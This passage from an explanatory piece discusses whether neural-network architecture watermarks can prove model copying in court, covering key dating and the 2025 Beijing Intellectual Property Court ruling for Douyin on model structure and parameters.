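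To persuade a court, the owner would first have to show that the key is older than the dispute. The 2021 proposal's three algorithms, which generate, embed and check the watermark, do not prove a key's date. By the exact count above, an average unrelated network matches about 1,900 of the 5.8 million possible keys, so a dishonest claimant could record a rival's network first and then choose a key that fits. Depositing a sealed copy of the key with a notary before releasing the network would prevent this.

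No reported court decision appears to have accepted an architecture watermark or a side-channel recording as proof of copying, but at least one court has compared architectures directly. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister company, in a dispute over a model that turns photographs of people into animated characters. According to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court found that the model of a competitor, Yiruike, was highly identical to Douyin's in its architecture and convolution-layer data. Yiruike submitted no evidence of substantial differences.

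The court rejected copyright protection and based its ruling on China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the judgment as the first in China to hold that this law protects a model's structure and parameters. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) reports that in September 2025 China's highest court included a case about AI model weights, probably this one, in a list meant to make rulings more consistent.

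Owners may also have simpler evidence than a watermark, such as staff in common with the suspect. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026) reviews three Chinese trade-secret cases about AI. In one, about a recommendation algorithm, the defendant's research team overlapped with the plaintiff's.

A watermark could still be useful when the owner suspects copying but cannot yet inspect the other model. The 2021 proposal describes a match as grounds for further arbitration. An owner with a dated key and a matching recording might persuade a court to order a direct comparison like the one that decided the Douyin case.
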